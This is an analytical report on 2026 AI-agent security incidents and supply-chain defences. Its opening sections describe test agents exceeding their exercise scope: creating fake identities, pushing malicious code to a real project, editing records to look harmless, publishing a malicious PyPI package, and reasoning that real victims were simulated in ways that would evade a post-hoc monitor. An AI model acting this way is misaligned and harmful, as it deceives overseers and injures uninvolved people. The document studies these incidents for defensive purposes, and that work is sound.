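In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was testing whether agents could find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the model makers' filters against hacking. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

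AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent running Mythos 5 that tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code as a pull request (a proposed change) and created several fake identities to press for its approval. When someone challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

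The maintainer refused the change, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The Record reported that the agent had "planted malicious code in a real software project", which makes the attempt sound more successful than it was. The agent did not need a software flaw, because anyone with a GitHub account can propose a change to a public project. A person reading the code stopped the attempt, and AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

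The institute reviewed all 122 runs of the test, which involved seven models, and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. One agent also posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI's agents had cooperated in a similar way through Artifactory.

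Impossible tasks may again have contributed. In some runs, AISI set up the instructions wrongly, so the agent thought it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agents also attacked outsiders in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it wasn't clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction.

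Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model's unauthorised actions affected real people and organisations. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

### Whether the model thought its victim was real

During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, better evidence should correct it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the agent's summary of its earlier work, added that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the agent continue in a simulation.

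After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every trial, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 trials. The explicit prohibition was much more effective than facts about the victim, but a 12% failure rate is too high for a safeguard that protects real people.

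The model's arguments were also poor. The maintainer's repository contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 often took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though a person using such an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and that conclusion allowed the attack to continue. The researchers describe this as likely "motivated reasoning".

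Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
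| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when the attack seemed too difficult, which makes its score of zero less reassuring. Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret. In 89% of its runs, Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

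The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents the cause as disputed between better training and awareness of the test. AISI's researchers are more cautious and say only that they can't separate the two. Anthropic has some independent support for the training explanation, because it found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

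### A malicious package that 15 systems installed

Mythos 5 had already done more damage in another test. Anthropic first described the case on 30 July, along with two others in which its models broke into outside systems. Another company built the exercises and told the models they had no access to the internet, but a configuration mistake left them connected to it.

In this test, Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to register, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the phone number that an email provider required. When this failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It then registered and published three versions of the package.

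Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Some security companies automatically install new packages to inspect them, so some of the 15 systems may have been scanners rather than ordinary users' machines. The model did not need a zero-day, because PyPI lets anyone with an account publish packages and the database accepted the leaked credentials.

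Anthropic first treated the case mainly as an operational failure because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. The company later changed its view. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same evidence one piece at a time. Mythos 5 stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

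Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors, which checks a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the attack because the model's false reasoning made the target look simulated. The company's live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably in tests.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In AISI's scenarios, the rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 1% or less. The two tests did not measure exactly the same thing, but the large gap suggests that the rates depend heavily on test design. Neither result is a reliable estimate of how often these models would attack someone in ordinary use.

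Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating these incidents as one problem. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he points out that OpenAI's agents found a way out of their sandbox, that Anthropic's tests were online by accident and that AISI allowed internet access on purpose. He sees a lack of monitoring as the failure common to all three. That is slightly unfair to AISI, whose general security monitoring raised the alarm, but the institute accepts that it had no monitoring built for the test.

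### The same methods without an AI attacker

Human criminals have had more success with malicious packages and pull requests than Mythos 5 did. In late March 2026, a group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising several popular projects, including the security scanner Trivy and LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to different AI models. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, TeamPCP got in through compromised PyPI packages and malicious pull requests. It then installed a program that stole cloud keys and GitHub tokens from the machines developers use to build software, and made money from the stolen credentials with the help of ransomware and extortion gangs.

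Google describes both the group TeamPCP and the malicious "skills" published for OpenClaw as threats to AI software, and does not report that the attackers used AI in either case. OpenClaw is an AI agent that users can extend with downloaded add-ons called skills. The attackers disguised their packages as useful skills, and the packages were dangerous because OpenClaw has wide access to the user's computer.

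In 2026, JFrog found a malicious npm package that posed as a harmless logging tool. Installing the package ran a script that downloaded the main malware from a Hugging Face repository, according to VPNCentral's *Malicious npm package abused Hugging Face*. The attackers also stored stolen data on Hugging Face, as the ARTEX agent later did. An attacker who uses Hugging Face this way doesn't need to run a server, and a company that uses the hub every day may not notice the extra traffic.

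### The cases compared

The table includes the Hugging Face intrusion for comparison.

| Case | Did a human set the goal? | Flaw or ordinary feature | Known damage | Evidence for AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor bypass | Yes | Zero-day, with a valid password | None | Moderate, from the style of the script |
| ARTEX models | Probably, but the person is unknown | Ordinary features | The operator's own keys | Strong, from the agent's leaked data |
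| AISI test | Only the exercise | Ordinary features | None found | Very strong, from full transcripts |
| PyPI package | Only the exercise | Ordinary features and leaked credentials | 15 installations and access to one database | Very strong, from full transcripts |
| TeamPCP | Yes | Malicious packages and pull requests | Stolen cloud keys and tokens, then extortion | None reported |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Only the exercise | Zero-days and leaked credentials | Stolen credentials, source code and private data | Very strong, from both companies' records |

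The evidence is strongest where an AI company or a government institute ran the model, because they had its transcripts. Investigators of a criminal attack usually have only what the attacker left behind, so they may miss AI's involvement or infer it too readily from the style of a script. Accidents during testing are therefore probably overrepresented in the table relative to deliberate attacks.

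### Whether attackers needed a zero-day

Of the four cases outside OpenAI in which an attacker used AI or was an AI, one involved a zero-day. If TeamPCP, the OpenClaw skills and the npm package are included, the count becomes one in seven. Seven cases are too few to give a general rate, and they may understate the use of zero-days, because researchers look for malicious packages, which are public, but a company may never notice a successful attack through an unknown flaw.

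The criminals' zero-day removed only the second barrier to logging in, so they still had to steal or buy a valid username and password for every target.

Leaked credentials are also easy to exploit because their owners react slowly. The identity-security site NHIMG reports that attackers try publicly exposed Amazon cloud credentials within 17 minutes on average, while organisations take an estimated 27 days to deal with a leaked secret. The two averages may come from different studies, but even if the 27-day estimate is several times too high, an attacker has days to use the credential.

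Credentials and lookalike packages are therefore the easier way in for an attacker who will accept any victim, but less clearly so for one who wants to enter a particular system. OpenAI's agents, for example, held leaked user tokens but still needed flaws in the dataset viewer to reach Hugging Face's internal systems.

Publishing a lookalike can be harder for an AI agent than for a person, because the agent first needs an account. In one of AISI's simulated runs, Mythos 5 gave up on a supply-chain attack after it failed to get an email account and could not register with GitHub because of a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. It similarly struggled to find a phone number in the PyPI case. A human operator can remove this obstacle by opening the account for the agent.

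Attackers can also exploit publicly known flaws on servers whose owners have not installed the fix. Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send an AI model thousands of prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and check that exploits for them worked. Companies that run their own repository servers face this risk. CISA has listed Artifactory's login bypass, CVE-2026-82329, as exploited.

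## Disclosing and patching flaws when AI finds them faster

A fix protects a customer only once someone installs it. Attackers began exploiting Artifactory's login bypass, CVE-2026-82329, four days after JFrog fixed it. AI models make delays in installing fixes more dangerous. They find more flaws for makers to fix and customers to patch, and they can help attackers work out from a patch what it repaired.

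### From report to installed fix

Researchers usually report a flaw privately to the software's maker and wait before publishing it. The maker reproduces the problem, writes a fix for each release line it supports, and publishes the fixes with an advisory. Customers then have to notice the advisory, test the new version with their own systems, and install it.

JFrog does all of this itself for its cloud service. Customers who host their own servers can start only when they learn of the fix, and some learned late. Version 7.133.6 fixed the SSRF flaw CVE-2026-65618 and came out on 3 February 2026, according to JFrog's *Artifactory End of Life*, but the advisory came 174 days later.

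| Flaw | First fix available | Advisory | First known exploitation | Added to KEV catalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42016 (unchecked token scope) | By 2 March | 27 July | Date not public | 11 September |
| CVE-2026-42018 (anonymous token) | By 27 July, later for older release lines | 12 August | Date not public | 11 September |
| CVE-2026-66384 (substituted container image) | By 12 August | 12 August | 9 July, by an AI agent | 27 August |
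| CVE-2026-82329 (login bypass) | 28 August | 28 August | 1 September | 2 September |

Publishing an advisory well after the fix gives customers who upgrade regularly some time to install it before attackers learn of the flaw. But customers who upgrade only for security reasons don't know they need the fix until the advisory appears. JFrog announced CVE-2026-42016 nearly five months after fixing it, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reports that CISA later listed it as exploited.

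Installing a fix can also break things. After the 27 July release, some Terraform repositories refused legitimate outside addresses until an administrator approved them. The 12 August release blocked some automated requests for container information from accounts without read permission. JFrog documented both changes, and both made the server safer, but a careful administrator would want to test them before installing them. Customers on the 7.161 line had to install four security releases in 32 days to stay up to date.

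### Counting the advisories

JFrog lists 43 Artifactory advisories from 27 July to 28 August 2026, compared with eight in all of 2024 and none in 2025. It had listed 20 between December 2021 and January 2026. It published 13 of the 43 recent advisories on 27 July, 25 on 12 August, four on 25 August and one on 28 August.

The new flaws are less severe on average. Of the 43, JFrog rated one critical, 17 high, 23 medium and two low, while three of the eight from 2024 were critical. A more thorough search probably found many smaller mistakes that earlier researchers had missed or ignored. According to the July release notes, however, attackers can combine smaller flaws into a critical attack.

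JFrog's advisories for the 43 flaws do not name the finders, but other public records identify at least 17 of them.

| Credited finder | Number | CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | 12 | CVE-2026-42016, 65617, 65618, 65921, 65923, 65926, 66014, 66018, 66381, 66384, 68758 and 69105 |
| Oligo Security | 2 | CVE-2026-65922 and 69106 |
| NetSPI | 2 | CVE-2026-42018 and 69107 |
| Ben Morris, with Claude and Anthropic Research | 1 | CVE-2026-68756 |

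The flaws OpenAI found vary widely in severity. Matthew Bryant's archive flaw scores 8.8 in MITRE's *CVE-2026-65921*, while Khai Tran's flaw, which leaks release names, scores 3.1 in Lutra Security's *Private Release Bundle versions may be disclosed under specific configurations* (2026). By late July, it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* had identified three of the flaws credited to OpenAI and noted that neither company would confirm whether the agents had used them. OpenAI's report a month later gave a CVE number for only one Artifactory flaw, CVE-2026-66384.

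The credits are a poor measure of how many flaws AI found. Lutra Security's *Potential insecure deserialization in JFrog Artifactory* (2026) credits Morris "in collaboration with Claude". Lutra Security's *Potential unauthorized artifact access in JFrog Artifactory* (2026) names only NetSPI's researcher, Daniil Vylegzhanin, although NetSPI also used Claude. An OpenAI employee credited with finding a flaw may have found it by hand, with a model's help, or by investigating what an agent had already done.

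The total for the year is also higher than 43. On 26 October JFrog fixed several more high-severity problems in Artifactory without publishing their CVE numbers.

### CVE-2026-82329

Artifactory consists of several services, and a new service proves it belongs to the installation with a secret called a join key. Administrators can set additional join keys, but most had no reason to. Yordan Ganchev of the security company watchTowr explained that an installation without an additional key received a "phantom" one (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). An attacker could use the phantom key to pose as an internal service and create administrator credentials.

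The server should have taken an empty setting to mean there was no additional key. JFrog fixed the flaw in six release lines. For customers who couldn't upgrade quickly, it suggested setting a random additional key and restarting the login service.

According to MITRE's *Potential authentication bypass leading to administrative access in Artifactory* (2026), JFrog reserved the CVE number on Friday 28 August and published the flaw about four hours later, with a severity score of 9.8. On Tuesday 1 September, watchTowr saw attackers exploiting it on watchTowr's honeypots. CISA added it to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog the next day. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-82329* gives 5 September as the deadline for US federal agencies, so those that waited for CISA's listing had three days to patch.

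The first attacks came from a small number of addresses, and watchTowr saw no mass scanning. Some attackers stopped once they knew the exploit worked, others listed the server's users and tokens, and a few created accounts so they could return. These attacks were on honeypots, which contain no real company's data, so they are good evidence that attackers had a working exploit but don't show how many companies the attackers broke into.

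Upgrading does not remove an account or token that an attacker has already created. A customer who patched after 1 September therefore also had to check the server's logs, delete unknown accounts and plugins, and replace exposed credentials.

JFrog's table lists 7.111.4 as the oldest affected version, but the MITRE record includes every version before 7.111.21. JFrog supports each self-hosted release line for only 18 months, so there may be no patch for older servers. Companies should assume those servers are vulnerable and move to a newer release line.

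JFrog published the flaw one day after OpenAI's technical report, but no public evidence shows that OpenAI's agents found or used it. The Stack notes that JFrog credited nobody and that OpenAI's report does not mention the flaw. The agents did read Artifactory's real join keys on 19 July, but they got them from a secrets store, which did not require a phantom key.

### Exposure while customers patch

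If customers installed a fix at times spread evenly over 30 days, the share still exposed after t days would be 1 − t/30. About 87% would still be exposed on day four, when attackers began using the login bypass, and about 73% on day eight, the federal deadline.

If customers instead patched evenly over seven days, 43% would be exposed on day four. The difference is larger if we count how long each server stays exposed after attacks begin. With 30-day patching, the average is 26²/(2 × 30), or 11.3 days per server. With seven-day patching, it is 3²/(2 × 7), or about 0.6 days. Patching about four times as fast cuts the average exposure by 94%, because many more customers finish before the attacks start.

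Real patching is less even, since some companies patch within hours and others never do. In *Tenable Security Intel Brief*, snarang describes a flaw in Gitea, a self-hosted service for storing source code. Gitea's developers released a fix on 27 July 2026, but the monitoring group Shadowserver still counted 8,393 vulnerable servers on 27 August. That is about 2% of Gitea's more than 400,000 installations, but the true share could be higher because a scan from the internet can't see servers on private networks.

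Artifactory servers should usually be on private networks, which protects them from strangers who scan the internet but not from someone who already controls a machine inside the company. OpenAI's agents attacked Artifactory from containers on the same internal network, so a company should not postpone a critical fix just because its server isn't public.

### How a patch reveals the flaw

Anyone with the old and new versions of a program can compare them to find what the maker repaired. This is quick because most of the code is usually the same. If the new version adds a check, the flaw was probably that the old version lacked it. Artifactory is largely written in Java, which is fairly readable when decompiled.

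The Stack reports that a comparison of versions and a public demonstration by the researcher Nicolas Krassas both suggested that the login bypass involved forged service identities. JFrog's advisory described the flaw only as an "authentication weakness", but its workaround named the setting involved. JFrog could hardly have kept the setting secret, because customers who couldn't upgrade needed the workaround.

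AI agents can also read decompiled code and probably make this comparison faster. No published account establishes that the attackers used AI on this patch, and four days is enough time for a skilled person to do the work without it.

JFrog has since made patches harder for outsiders to study. Customers must now log in to get new self-hosted releases, and JFrog is withholding details of the 26 October fixes until it finishes a disclosure review. *Distribution Release Notes* announces the same policy for another JFrog product, which delivers finished software to other sites.

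This should slow down attackers who don't have a customer account, but an attacker who has or steals one can still compare the versions. Customers also can't tell whether a flaw affects a feature they use or whether an attacker would need a login, so an administrator may find it harder to justify an emergency upgrade. Withholding details for a few weeks seems reasonable if the maker at least states how serious the problem is, as JFrog did for Artifactory.

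### JFrog's argument for fast fixes

JFrog argues that AI's ability to find zero-days can help defenders more than attackers if software makers react immediately. Security teams can run the same models that attackers use on their own products and fix the flaws first. But a maker that leaves a reported flaw unfixed for weeks gives attackers time to find it too. JFrog concludes that how quickly makers fix flaws is now the leading factor in security.

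The number of advisories partly supports this. OpenAI's staff reported at least 12 flaws that JFrog has now fixed, and attackers are not known to have used most of them. Calculations about patching also support it, since patching slightly faster can greatly reduce exposure once attackers have an exploit.

JFrog has not always met its own standard. It took about four months to disclose the anonymous-token flaw that NetSPI had reported, and some older release lines still had no fix for it in July. OpenAI reported the refresh-token flaw on 6 July, and JFrog published its advisory three weeks later. That is slow by JFrog's standard, though not unusually slow for a company that has to test several release lines.

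Frequent releases can also conflict with fast patching. In June 2026, JFrog moved its Distribution product to an automated process to deliver patches faster. It also told customers that not all the extra releases required immediate action and that they could keep to their preferred schedule. This advice is sensible for minor updates, but customers who follow it need a clear warning when a release fixes something urgent.

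Fast patching does not protect customers from a flaw that attackers find before the maker does. An AI agent exploited the container cache flaw on 9 July, 34 days before JFrog's advisory. JFrog accepts that customers also need other layers of defence, and advises them to assume agents will find and use anything they can reach.

### Whether OpenAI was fully patched within two days

JFrog cites OpenAI as its example of fast remediation. In an update on 5 August, JFrog wrote that OpenAI had been "fully patched" less than two days after the first security event. The dates in OpenAI's technical report don't support this claim.

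OpenAI opened a security incident on the evening of 5 July and had a rebuilt Artifactory server online less than six hours later. The response was fast, but the rebuild worked around the flaw OpenAI knew about instead of patching it.

The agents regained internet access about 52 hours after OpenAI opened the incident, and they exploited the cache and RubyGems flaws within the following week. JFrog released its public fix for the cache flaw on 12 August. It released the RubyGems fix on 27 July, if that flaw is CVE-2026-65617. OpenAI could have received early versions of the fixes, but its systems were clearly not fully patched by 7 July.

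The agents first broke out in May, so the 5 July incident wasn't the first security event either. Counting from May makes JFrog's claim even harder to defend.

JFrog may have meant the response that began on 20 July, when OpenAI applied protections against the RubyGems flaw. OpenAI also worked with JFrog to reproduce the flaws and test the patches. But OpenAI blocked its research containers from using Artifactory the same day and later removed the product from that environment, so this would be an odd example of a customer running a patched system. The most generous reading is that OpenAI quickly protected itself against the flaws the two companies knew about. A server protected against known flaws can still contain zero-days, as this one did.

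### More reports than fixes

JFrog is a large company that can assign staff to handle many reports, but many open-source projects have only a few maintainers, some of them volunteers. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found, including through Project Glasswing. In November 2026, the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

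Only about 4% of the flaws in VulnCheck's count were marked as fixed. The true share could be higher, since maintainers may fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger, and they need time to act on recent reports. Even so, the gap between reported and fixed flaws is far too large to support the idea that AI discovery quickly makes software safer, because attackers can still use models to find any reported flaw that hasn't been fixed.

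Fixing the flaws would also give customers more patches to install. Clubic reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and found that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

Although the share has stayed steady, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled along with the total. If 1.4% of 100,000 flaws are exploited, attackers are using about 1,400, compared with under 700 for a total less than half as large. The share for 2026 could still rise, because attackers have had little time to exploit the newest flaws.

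Customers need not treat every patch as an emergency, because the share of flaws that are exploited is low. But that share is an average for all software, and it is a poor guide to repository servers. CISA has listed at least four of the 43 Artifactory flaws, or about 9%, as exploited. The sample is small, and one of the listings is for the flaw that OpenAI's agent used in a test. Even so, a company that runs Artifactory should expect a much larger share of its patches to be urgent than the average for all software.

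### Legal deadlines

CISA gave US federal agencies 14 days to deal with the container cache flaw, but three days each for the login bypass and the Gitea flaw. Most of the exposed Gitea servers, as snarang points out, belong to operators that no deadline covers.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act instead puts duties on the makers of software and connected devices. Under the text adopted in 2024, the reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most of the others from 11 December 2027. A maker that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These reports go to a national cybersecurity team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the maker must also inform affected users.

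Attackers began exploiting the login bypass ten days before those duties began to apply. Earlier duties would probably have made little difference, because JFrog had already released a fix and CISA listed the flaw within a day of the first known attack. The duties could matter more when an exploited flaw has no fix and only the maker and one customer know about it.

JFrog was in that position in July 2026, after OpenAI reported the flaw its agents had used. It's unclear whether the Act would have required JFrog to tell the authorities. The Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a malicious actor has used without the system owner's permission. OpenAI had not given its agents permission to take over the server, but a maker could argue that a model trying to pass a test is not a malicious actor.

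## Signing, provenance, safer formats and scanning for models

Users can't patch a flaw that the maker doesn't know about, so they also need checks that work when an attacker controls the server. Developers have built several for packages, such as digests, signatures and build records. In principle these work fairly well for models too, but few people who download models can rely on them yet. They also can't detect a harmful model that comes from the account the user chose. Safer file formats and scanners address part of that problem.

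### Pinning a digest

To pin an artifact, a user records its digest from a source they trust and keeps it with their own code. On each later download, the client computes the digest of the file it received and stops if it doesn't match the recorded one. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* points out that pip, the standard installer for Python packages, has offered this since version 8.0. Container tools can request an image by its digest instead of its name.

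A model is a folder of files, so a digest of the weights alone doesn't detect changes to the configuration or code. On Hugging Face, a user can pin a commit hash, which depends on the contents of every file in the repository. But the client has to recompute the hashes from the files it receives, because a compromised server can return any files in response to a request for that commit.

Large models are slow to check. NVIDIA's catalogue lists one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 at 131 GB, which takes over two minutes to hash at one gigabyte per second. That hardly matters on a machine that loads the model once a month, but it slows down a service that starts new machines all day. Such a service may check the files once and then load them from a shared disk, where someone could change them after the check.

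Pinning a digest, like pinning a revision, doesn't help if the file was malicious from the start, and someone has to approve a new pin for each release, including releases that fix security flaws.

### What a model signature covers

If the publisher signs the digest of each release, the user only has to know who the publisher should be and doesn't need a new digest each time.

With Sigstore, an open-source signing system, publishers don't have to guard a private key for years. The publisher logs in with an ordinary account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links a temporary key to that account. *Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore hashes the content into a short digest and signs the digest. A public log records the signature.

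The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, applies this to whole folders. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest that lists the hash of every file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into pieces for the model). The publisher signs the manifest and ships the signature as a separate file, so signing doesn't change the weights. Publishers who don't want to log in through Sigstore can sign with a company certificate or their own key.

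The user's tool hashes the files again, compares them with the manifest and verifies the signature. The user also has to tell the tool whose signature to expect, because a check that accepted any valid signature would also accept an attacker's. IBM's instructions for its Granite models, for example, name both an email address and the login service that confirms it.

Some publishers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that this allows an attack through templates and other files that people add or edit after signing. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but the paper reports that this is rare on open hubs, where people treat templates as code they can change.

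Someone who steals a publisher's account could sign a second version of a model, and Sigstore's log would record that signature as well. The publisher could discover the theft only by checking the log for entries they did not make. Google (2025) therefore overstates what the log can do when it recommends Sigstore partly on the grounds that it rules out "split-view attacks", so that any user gets exactly the same model.

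### Who signs models today

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and it calls itself the first major model hub to do so. IBM signs every Granite 4.0 checkpoint (a saved set of weights) on Hugging Face, although its instructions describe signing as experimental. Google described version 1.0 of Sigstore's signing tool as stable in April 2025, but *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released six months later, is labelled "alpha".

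OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Google's Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but describes the work there as a prototype. Kaggle signed each model during upload, using the uploader's identity, and then displayed its status as "signed". Publishers didn't have to do anything more, and most probably wouldn't sign if they did. But an intruder who controls the hub could display the same status next to a false file. To check for this, a user can download the signature and verify it on their own machine.

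Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* describes an older method, in which a publisher uploads a public key to their account and the hub marks commits signed with the matching private key as "verified". Unsigned commits have no mark, so few users are likely to notice a missing signature. In July 2026, Hugging Face listed commit signing and several scanners among its security features, but no check of OMS signatures. People who download Granite from the hub have to run that check themselves.

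A signature proves who published a model's weights, but not that the weights are safe. Hugging Face gives the same warning about files in signed commits. The Open-OSS account could have put a valid signature on its fake privacy filter. OpenSSF writes that users of a signed hub no longer have to guess whether a model came from "Meta" or a spoofed account. Users still have to know the right account name and read it carefully.

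### Build provenance

A provenance record describes how an artifact was produced. SLSA, a security framework for software builds, specifies a record of the source code and build system. in-toto provides a common format, a signed statement that identifies an artifact by its digest and makes a claim about it. ralphbean's *OMS model signature and other attestations* explains that a model signature, an SLSA record and a list of components can all take this form. To use the record, a client verifies its signature, confirms that the digest matches the downloaded file, and compares the source and build system with the expected ones.

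Hugging Face introduced trusted publishing on 8 June 2026. Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) compares it to similar features at npm and PyPI. The publisher first tells the hub which code repository may publish the model, and preferably which branch and workflow. When an automated build job runs there, it sends the hub a signed proof of its identity and receives a token that lasts one hour and works for one model repository. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* adds that each upload includes a reference to the identity behind it.

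This is a good defence against leaked credentials. The 14 tokens that OpenAI's agents found in a public dataset worked until someone revoked them, whereas a token of this kind would have expired within the hour. It is weak evidence of provenance, because it identifies the job that uploaded the weights, and the training often took place elsewhere. An attacker who gets a malicious change into the code repository can also use it to publish.

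### Why models are hard to rebuild

A stronger check for ordinary software is to build the program again and compare the results. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites tests in which over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, were identical when rebuilt. Hardly anyone could do this for a large model. A second training run would cost about as much as the first, and it would usually produce different weights because of small differences in the order in which processors add numbers.

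The alternative is to record training as it happens. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) mentions several systems that do this. AIBoMGen produces signed records of the datasets and the training environment, and Atlas relies on protected hardware and public logs. Users have to trust the record because nobody can repeat the run to check it.

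Many people also run a quantized copy of a model instead of the weights that the publisher signed. A third party usually makes this copy, which stores the numbers less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. The third party can sign the copy, but the signature does not establish that the copy is a faithful conversion of the original. A conversion takes little compute to repeat, so Liu and Tsai checked whether an outsider could repeat it for 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories. None recorded enough information to reproduce the file bit for bit, partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment.

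In four repositories that Liu and Tsai examined more closely, the published details alone were not enough to reproduce any of the files in a popular 4-bit format. When they added one missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part of the weights, seven of the eight files they tried matched on ordinary x86 processors. Publishers could therefore solve much of the problem by keeping better records. They could also build with a setting that gave identical results on every machine tested and made the model's predictions only 0.06% worse.

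The match has to be exact. When Liu and Tsai allowed for harmless differences between build environments, small changes to about 0.2% of the weights could go unnoticed, and a targeted edit evaded their statistical test. Even an exact match proves only that nobody tampered with the conversion, because an attacker can design the original weights so that a correct conversion produces a harmful model.

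### The Update Framework

A compromised server can cause harm without forging a signature, by withholding a security update or by continuing to distribute an old version that the publisher signed. The Update Framework (TUF), a design for software update systems, addresses these freeze attacks as well as replaced files.

TUF divides the signing among four roles, which SecurityHive's *Defending Against Update Attacks* names as root, targets, snapshot and timestamp:

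- The root keys determine which keys count for the other roles. Changes need signatures from several root keys, so stealing one is not enough.
- The targets keys sign the digests of the files.
- The snapshot key signs a list of the current versions, which prevents a server from mixing files from different releases.
- The timestamp key signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest.

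A client refuses to update if the timestamp has expired or if the server offers a lower version than before. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular timestamps by far the most controversial part of the design, because they address a fairly narrow threat. The threat is realistic for a repository server, since an intruder may want customers to stay on a version with a known flaw.

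How much TUF protects depends on where the keys are kept. *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013) proposed TUF for PyPI and argued that an attacker would have to steal several independently stored keys. But in the basic version, PyPI itself signs new packages so that they are available at once, and the keys for this have to be on a running server. A critic in the forum discussion of *PEP 458* objected that the plan would protect only against a break-in to PyPI's storage, and not against malicious packages published in the normal way. The critic was right about malicious packages, but the plan could protect against more than a storage break-in, because a client could also use PyPI's signatures to detect a file that a company's proxy repository had replaced.

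Adoption has been slow. Python's developers accepted the proposal, but pip's task for it, *Implement PEP-458* (jku, 2020), was opened in July 2020 and was still open and marked "blocked" in May 2025. Hugging Face's list of security features does not include TUF. A model hub would face the same difficulty as PyPI because it publishes strangers' uploads immediately and must keep a key available to sign them.

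### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so a company can quickly check whether it uses a library with a newly discovered flaw. The AI version covers models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance, according to IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*. Models need such a list because a model on a hub may be a fine-tune (a model trained further on new data) of another fine-tune, or a quantized copy of a merger of several models. If the model at the start of the chain turns out to be malicious, people who use its descendants need to know.

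Erfan and colleagues used a standard tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool fills in a machine-readable form from a model's page and files. The forms scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness. Every form had the required basics, such as a version, but only 39% named any datasets and only 0.2% had a meaningful description.

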